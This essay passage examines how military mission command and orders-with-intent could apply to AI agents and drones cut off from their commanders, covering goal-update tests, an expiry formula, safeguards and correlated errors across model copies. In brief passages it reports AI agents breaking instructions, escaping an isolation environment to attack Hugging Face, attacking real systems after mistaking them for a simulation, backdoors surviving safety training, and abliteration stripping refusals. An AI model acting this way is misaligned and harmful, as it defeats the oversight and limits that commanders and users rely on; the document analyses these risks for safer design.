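Tests of whether AI agents act on new instructions have had mixed results. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the original instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, although Claude usually switched when it used extended reasoning. GPT-5.1 also resisted drift best, so a model can hold firmly to a goal and still give it up on command.

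*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents whose goals changed partway through a task. Most of those that adapted finished the new task within about ten actions. A robot in *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026) took longer. When told to place cream cheese instead of alphabet soup, it did so in all 15 runs, but only after it had finished with the soup. A drone that behaved this way would finish patrolling its old route before moving to the new one.

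*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) distinguishes an agent that never received an update from one that has the update in its context and still acts on the old version. Better communications would help only the first agent. In all these tests somebody delivered the new instruction, so they don't show what an agent does when its orders lapse and nobody tells it.

### How long to act without news

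Richard and colleagues recommend setting conditions under which test evidence expires and no longer justifies keeping a system in service. Orders could have expiry conditions too. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no army uses it.

Suppose that in any hour there is a small, constant chance that the commander will drop or replace the intent, at a rate of λ per hour. The probability that the intent still holds t hours after the last contact is then e^(−λt). Acting gains g per hour while it holds and costs c per hour once it does not. The expected value of acting at time t is

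g × e^(−λt) − c × (1 − e^(−λt))

This starts at g and falls steadily. It reaches zero when e^(−λt) = c ÷ (g + c), so the agent should stop after

t = (1/λ) × ln(1 + g/c) hours

This example uses λ = 0.1, so an intent lasts ten hours on average, and starts at 0200, when the drones lost contact. It assumes that they have enough fuel and that the order says "until further notice". The last column adds up the expected gains and losses to 0900, in hours of useful watching.

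| Cost of acting on a lapsed intent | Stop after | Time | Net value by 0900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the gain (c = g/4) | 16.1 hours | 1806 | +4.5 |
| Equal to the gain (c = g) | 6.9 hours | 0856 | +3.1 |
| Four times the gain (c = 4g) | 2.2 hours | 0414 | −2.8 |

At 0900 there is about an even chance that the intent still holds. If staying after the intent has lapsed does as much harm as staying while it holds does good, the drones should have left four minutes earlier, but they have still been useful on balance. If it does four times as much harm, they should have left before dawn, and by 0900 they have probably done more harm than good. Unarmed drones filming an empty bridge waste little except fuel, so their time limit can be long. An armed drone over the same bridge might fire on refugees or on a returning friendly patrol, so its limit should be much shorter.

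The weakest assumption is that intent lapses at a constant rate. The commander who wrote "until 0600" expected the withdrawal to take about that long, so his intent was unlikely to lapse at 0300 and almost certain to have lapsed by 0900. When a commander knows roughly how long the task will take, a deadline is better than the formula, which is for orders that lack one. Nobody has measured λ for real orders, and if intents lapse twice as fast as the designer assumed, the right limit is half as long.

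The purpose may also remain after a task lapses. If the brigade changed its route at 0230, watching the bridge became useless, but the commander still wanted to avoid a surprise. A drone that reaches its limit should therefore stop the task. How much latitude it has determines whether it may then look for another way to serve the purpose.

If we take Taniguchi's five years as the average life of Onoda's order, and assume a year of needless fighting did as much harm as a useful year did good, the formula gives a stopping point of three and a half years, in the middle of 1948. Going on for 29 years would have made sense only if a useful year did about 330 times as much good as a needless one did harm. Onoda and his companions killed about 30 islanders.

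## The safeguards armies use, and which of them work for machines

An expiry time in the drones' orders would have brought them home from the bridge. Armies have several other safeguards against misread intent, overreach and drift. Nearly all of these are applied before a subordinate loses contact or after he regains it, because nobody can supervise him in between. They help the drones only if their effect lasts while the link is down.

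### The backbrief and the rehearsal

A backbrief lets a commander catch a misreading in time to correct it. Officers often combine it with other checks. In Chief Executive's *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me*, an American officer recalls checking in several ways that his team understood the plan before an operation in Iraq.

Backbriefs tend to miss misreadings of intent that show up only when the plan fails. Shattuck's company commanders had briefed their orders back before the surprise reports arrived, and they still often missed the intent. A lieutenant can accurately describe how he will watch a bridge without saying what he would do about a ford, so his commander has to ask.

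*The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020), a student monograph by a US Air Force major, preferred a person who acknowledges an order in words or by body language to a machine that shows "a blinking green light". Language models have since weakened that objection because they can restate an order and answer questions about it. But a model can restate an order and still not follow it. OpenAI's long-running model published its results on GitHub despite an instruction to post them only to Slack. A commander would have to compare what an agent says it will do with what it does in simulation.

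A backbrief also goes out of date if the agent keeps summarising its own instructions, because the summaries tend to drop prohibitions first. Engineers can deal with this without a communications link by storing the original order where the agent cannot rewrite it and adding it back to the model's context after every summary.

In a rehearsal, units walk through the operation together, often on a model of the ground, and find where their plans conflict. Software can rehearse far more often than soldiers can. Between receiving the order and taking off, the drones' model could fly the night's mission hundreds of times in simulation, with the enemy in different places. The rehearsal covers only events that a person or a random generator puts into the simulation. Unlike soldiers, a drone that has rehearsed a mission 500 times might also mistake the real one for another rehearsal. Claude Mythos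 5 made a similar mistake when it wrongly concluded that the real internet was a simulation and then attacked real systems.

### Control measures

Boundaries, deadlines and lists of actions that need approval let neighbouring units plan around a subordinate, and following them takes little judgement. They fail when the subordinate ignores them, as Steinmetz did with the roads. Software can remove that choice if, as Davidovic recommends, the limits are written in code that the language model can't control. A limit written only as an instruction is weaker, because somebody has to remember to supply it and the agent has to keep track of it for hours.

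Coded limits can fail too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of an environment that OpenAI had built to isolate them, so the code has to run where the agent cannot reach or change it. A boundary works only if the drone can determine its own position, and an enemy who jams the radio may well jam satellite navigation too. A deadline needs only a clock, which makes "until 0600" the most reliable limit in the bridge order.

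When the link fails, any action listed as needing approval becomes forbidden, because nobody can approve it. The commander probably wants that for firing a missile, but may not want it for a short flight to look at the ford. Whoever writes the list has to decide, for each action, whether the machine may take it without approval when the link is down.

### Liaison officers

A liaison officer works in a neighbouring headquarters, where he explains his own commander's intentions and reports back on the neighbour's plans. The Joint Staff J7, which trains senior American headquarters, says that horizontal coordination, trust and shared understanding allow land, sea and air forces to support one another.

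At the Marne, Kluck and Bülow communicated too little to work out a joint plan, and the British marched into the gap between their armies. But communication by word of mouth can leave an officer's authority unclear. On 8 September 1914 Moltke again sent Lieutenant Colonel Hentsch round the army headquarters, this time with only spoken instructions. The next day Hentsch told Kluck's staff to retreat. Historians still argue about whether he had the authority, and there are no written instructions to settle the question.

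For the drones, a person can do most of this job in advance by explaining to the artillery staff how the machines behave when the link fails. Because software can be copied, unlike an officer, the artillery headquarters could also run the drones' model itself, give it the same order, and ask where it would go if it saw the enemy at the ford. The copy would lack whatever the drones had seen since 0200, and the same model can answer differently on different runs, so the gunners would get a list of likely positions rather than a certain one. This suggestion follows from how the software works, and it needs testing before anyone fires based on it.

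### Shared training

Training together teaches a subordinate the part of the intent that the commander never writes down. Training together also matters when command changes hands. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* points out that anyone who takes over must grasp the mission's purpose at once.

Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tried to speed this up with a pocket-sized folding card that guides a company commander through an informal discussion. He describes a situation, states his intent and asks a series of "what if" questions. After each answer, he asks for the reasoning behind it and explains his own. The card's instructions are to take one question at a time, because in interviews many commanders had asked several in a row without discussing why an answer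 did or did not fit their intent.

The researchers tested the method on 166 soldiers in 49 teams. The soldiers spent about 25 minutes learning to use the card and then filled in a questionnaire. They talked through one tactical scenario and one social scenario, such as a soldier whose marriage is failing, for 45 to 75 minutes, and filled in the questionnaire again. It measured how closely subordinates' answers matched their leader's, and how attached team members felt to each other and to their task. All three measures rose by a statistically significant amount.

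The paper shows those three gains as bar charts without effect sizes, so a reader can tell that they were probably not due to chance, but not whether they were large enough to matter in the field. It reports effect sizes only for soldiers' opinions. How much a soldier felt he had learned about the leader's intent accounted for 36 percent of the variation in satisfaction with the tool and 31 percent of the variation in how useful he found it. Seventy percent said they had learned something about that intent, and average ratings ran from 3.5 to 3.7 out of 5, which the researchers describe as tending towards neutral.

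The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the card helped more than any other hour of discussion would have. Some of the "commanders" were captains the researchers had picked at random to lead strangers, so the teams were partly learning how one captain answers two scenarios. The teams answered the second questionnaire right after the discussion, and nobody tested them on an unexpected event weeks later.

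The method should still carry over to machines more easily than most army training, because it produces a set of questions with the commander's answers and reasons. An officer takes those in gradually and forgets some, but a brigade could write them down and give them to the drones' model with every order. Klein's commanders seldom wrote sentences like "If you saw the enemy at a crossing you had not been told to watch, I would want one of you to come back and tell me." When a new commander arrives, the staff would have to replace the file, or the drones would act on the previous commander's habits.

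Angus Fletcher, a professor of story science, and Lieutenant Colonel Tom Gaines, a signal officer, studied special operations teams and propose another training scheme in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They want intent reduced to one critical action and one reason, with priorities ranked so that "take that hill" and "don't lose any soldiers" never have equal priority. This suits software well because it supplies the ranking that a weighted list needs. Another of their exercises does not transfer at all, because it relies on the soldier's pulse. They advise a soldier who thinks the plan has collapsed to vividly recall an earlier success and notice whether his pulse settles. If it does, they say, the alarm was false and he should stick to the plan. Fletcher and Gaines say they tested their method in scientific trials, but the essay gives no results.

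### Latitude earned through experience

A good commander gives more freedom to subordinates who have used it well. Michael thinks the same should hold for autonomous weapons, and that a weapon operating without supervision needs far more testing than one with a person nearby to correct it. He cites Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider's survey of soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground. The soldiers considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them.

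Familiarity can make people trust a system more without making it more reliable. According to a U.S. Army reading list, a 2021 paper by Captain Nathanial Catt distinguishes between relying on a poor system and refusing to use a good one. He wants operators to be able to ask a system why it reached a conclusion, so that their trust matches its performance. Time together is not a reliable guide with people either. Shattuck found that months of service under a commander made no visible difference.

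A machine's good record in one task is also weaker evidence of how it will do in the next than a soldier's would be. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites METR's results, in which Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Commanders assume that a captain who can plan a river crossing can also read a map. A model's abilities are too uneven for that assumption, so the drones would have to earn latitude separately for watching, reporting and leaving their area.

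An update to the model also puts its track record in doubt. The new version has the same name and may behave similarly, but the old version earned the record. Armed forces that want to give machines latitude as they earn it would have to tie each permission to a particular version and retest after every change. Nichols accepts this and re-evaluates his own models whenever he modifies them.

### Shattuck's exercise as a test for a model

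After his experiment, Shattuck proposed that units repeat it as training. The executive officer, the unit's second-in-command, writes three to five surprise reports. The commander and each subordinate reason aloud on video about how to respond, and then watch the recordings together.

The executive officer is supposed to look for the cause of a mismatch, such as too much reliance on the written order. In 2000 the equipment was a camera, a video recorder and a television. The four battalion commanders in the original study found the method worthwhile, but Shattuck did not measure whether anyone improved.

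A brigade could use the exercise to run the blind comparison of officers and models suggested earlier:

1. The model gets the order, maps and annexes that the officers get.
2. Someone other than the commander writes the reports. Some of them break the plan and some leave it intact, because otherwise a model that departs from every order would score well.
3. Before seeing any answers, the commander records what he would want done and why, which other actions he would accept, and which he would forbid.
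4. The model and several officers answer the same reports, and a clerk puts the answers into one format so that the commander cannot tell whose they are.
5. The commander scores them.

The third step answers Stewart's objection because it accepts more than one answer. The brigade could also use the ranking measure that Winner and colleagues tested. Suppose the commander ranks four responses to the enemy at the ford, from best to worst: send one drone back to report, look from the edge of the area, keep filming the bridge, and fly everything to the ford. One model swaps the first two, and another swaps the first and the last. Both miss the commander's first choice, but the usual rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, is 0.8 for the first model and −0.8 for the second.

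The brigade can test which parts of an order affect a model's report, because a model can start afresh each time, whereas an officer would remember the first report. It can delete the clause about the withdrawal, which states the order's purpose, and run the report again. If the model's answer stays the same, it was not using the purpose, whatever reasons it gave. The same test works for the boundary, the deadline and the higher commander's intent.

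Repeated testing also gives a much tighter estimate of how often serious overreach occurs. If a commander has watched an officer in 20 exercises without a serious overreach, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If a model gets through 3,000 varied and representative simulated nights without one, that upper limit falls to about 0.1 percent.

Four things stand between a brigade and that second figure:

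- **The commander's time.** He can answer perhaps five reports in an afternoon. Running those five 600 times each shows how consistent the model is, and says little about a sixth.
- **The judge.** A second model could do the scoring, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models used as judges overrate weaker models, especially ones from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.
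- **Hidden behaviour.** Anthropic has trained experimental models with behaviour that appeared only on a trigger and survived later safety training. A test that never includes the trigger will not find it.
- **The model that flies.** A drone without a link has to carry its model on board, so it will probably carry a small one. Good results from the largest models, which run in data centres, don't apply to it.

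### When every copy makes the same mistake

Ten drones running one model differ from ten officers in how their mistakes fall. Suppose each officer misreads an order with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k of the ten misread it is

C(10, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(10−k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k officers from ten. Adding up the cases from six to ten gives 4.7 percent, so a majority goes wrong together on about one night in twenty. Ten identical copies that see the same thing all misread the order or all read it correctly, so a majority goes wrong on 30 percent of nights. On average three in ten misread the order in both cases.

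The middle row of the table assumes that the ten share a single reading on half of all nights and that each forms its own on the other half.

| | At least one misreads | Six or more misread | All ten misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent officers | 97% | 5% | 0.0006% |
| Half shared, half independent | 64% | 17% | 15% |
| Identical copies | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The best row depends on the job. To warn the brigade about the ford, one drone that understands the purpose may be enough, and independent minds almost never all fail at once. To keep out of the neutral country, every drone has to understand the limit, and the copies do better at this because none of them strays on 70 percent of nights. Armies usually worry about the first kind of failure, but the second may matter more near a frontier or a friendly artillery barrage.

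Real subordinates fall between these extremes. Officers in one battalion read the same order and went through the same schools, so an ambiguous phrase can mislead all of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point about AI models that if some questions are hard for everyone, models will agree more than chance predicts without copying one another. So the 5 percent is too low for officers. The 30 percent is probably too high for drones, because each one sees a different piece of ground and the same model can vary between runs. But the Hugging Face attack, in which almost all the agents ran on one model and acted together, suggests that the true figure can still be close to 30 percent.

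A brigade might try to regain independence by buying its drones' software from several companies. Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. They also cite earlier work in which changing a model's prompt or randomness setting did not fix the sameness of its output.

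*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Any two sensible forecasters, including humans, would show some of this correlation, because a surprising outcome makes both wrong in the same direction. Neither study tested how models read orders, and both used models that are now old. Even so, the results make it unsafe to assume that models from three suppliers will interpret an order independently.

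### Punishment and relief from command

The king sent Steinmetz home, and Hindenburg and Ludendorff had François removed. Dismissals like these remove a dangerous commander and warn the others. They also give every officer a personal reason to stay within his authority, even when he is out of contact, because he will have to explain his actions later.

A machine has no such reason. Nichols writes that a commander can pull an agent off a mission, but the agent has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind. Developers can penalise bad conduct during training, but only if their scoring detects it.

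Removal works for machines, but a brigade may have to remove more than the one that failed. When an army dismisses a general, the other generals stay. If one drone crosses a frontier because of a flaw in its model, every drone running that model has the same flaw, and a careful brigade would have to ground them all. Engineers who fix the model also fix every copy.

Responsibility then falls on people. Nichols assigns it to the commander who fielded the agents, even for orders that one agent gives another and no human wrote. Annett and Giordano, in their 2025 article for INSS, the National Defense University's research institute, divide it among designers, operators and commanders, and want a continuous archive of what the system did and what people told it. Nichols also wants units to keep records of model versions, orders, taskings and human interventions. When communications are denied,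 the record exists only on board and is lost if the drone is lost. A commander who must answer for acts he could not see and cannot reconstruct has good reason to grant very little latitude.

### Can a machine be a subordinate?

Nichols, a major and cyber officer in the US Air Force, thinks commanders should treat agents as subordinates and stop calling them tools. He argues that mission command needs someone to receive the intent, and the Joint Chiefs' 2012 paper on the subject calls for subordinates to carry it out when cut off. He would organise agents under human commanders, qualify them on real missions and let them earn trust by how they perform out of contact. He proposes starting with about six officers, each commanding a unit of ten people and many agents for a year. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber work and stop short of physical force.

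His evidence comes from a hobby project. Since 2023 he has run dozens of agents in his basement to buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers do. He says that the agents act within his intent when he is unreachable, and that he learned to express that intent by failing first. He gives no figures for how often they get it wrong. A bad purchase costs him money, and he concedes that nobody audits him and that his basement setup does not translate to combat.

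INSS published the opposite view a year earlier. Annett and Giordano write that AI systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent" or weigh the moral consequences of what they do, so people must be able to intervene at every level. They support this with two book chapters from 2020, which predate current language models, and they measured nothing themselves. In tests since then, the newest models keep to a stated goal for hours, but agents still break limits that nobody spelled out.

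The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Annett and Giordano would allow more latitude for gathering and sorting intelligence, which is the bridge drones' job, and Nichols would not yet give his agents weapons. They disagree about what should happen at 0200. Annett and Giordano want a person able to redirect the system at any time, which is impossible once the link fails. Nichols would let the drones continue if they had qualified.

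A harder disagreement concerns refusal. Dalrymple, in the thesis that the U.S. Army summarises, values human subordinates partly because they can refuse an unethical order. Nichols uses a technique called abliteration to remove his models' trained tendency to decline requests. He has a fair reason, since companies build in refusals to limit their own liability, and a model that declines to discuss weapons is little use to an army. For military use he would train models on the law of war and have officials certify them. But he also argues that respect for a chain of command requires the ability to break a rule. Soldiers use that ability partly by refusing orders, which a model stripped of its refusals can no longer do.

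Fletcher and Gaines would rule machines out from the start. In their Modern War Institute essay, they argue that both the giver and the receiver of intent must be leaders, meaning people who can picture a future and bring it about. Their example of a good receiver is a soldier who sees that the unit he was meant to cover has moved on, and so leaves the hill alone. A brigade can test whether a model behaves this way without settling whether it has that kind of vision.

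Hill and Niemi question the premise, shared by both camps, that decentralising is right. They argue that history does not support it, since the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple won by giving the men in them no independent decisions to make. They accept delegation when communications fail. But they expect automation to move control upwards, because machines coordinate too fast for a junior officer to intervene, which leaves control with whoever set the system up.

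Their point is stronger than it was in 2017 because many drones can now run copies of the same software. If ten brigades give different orders to drones that run the same model, execution looks decentralised, but one company's training determines how the drones interpret all ten orders. In that respect, a commander who treats such a drone as his subordinate shares it with every other commander who uses the model and with the engineers who trained it.
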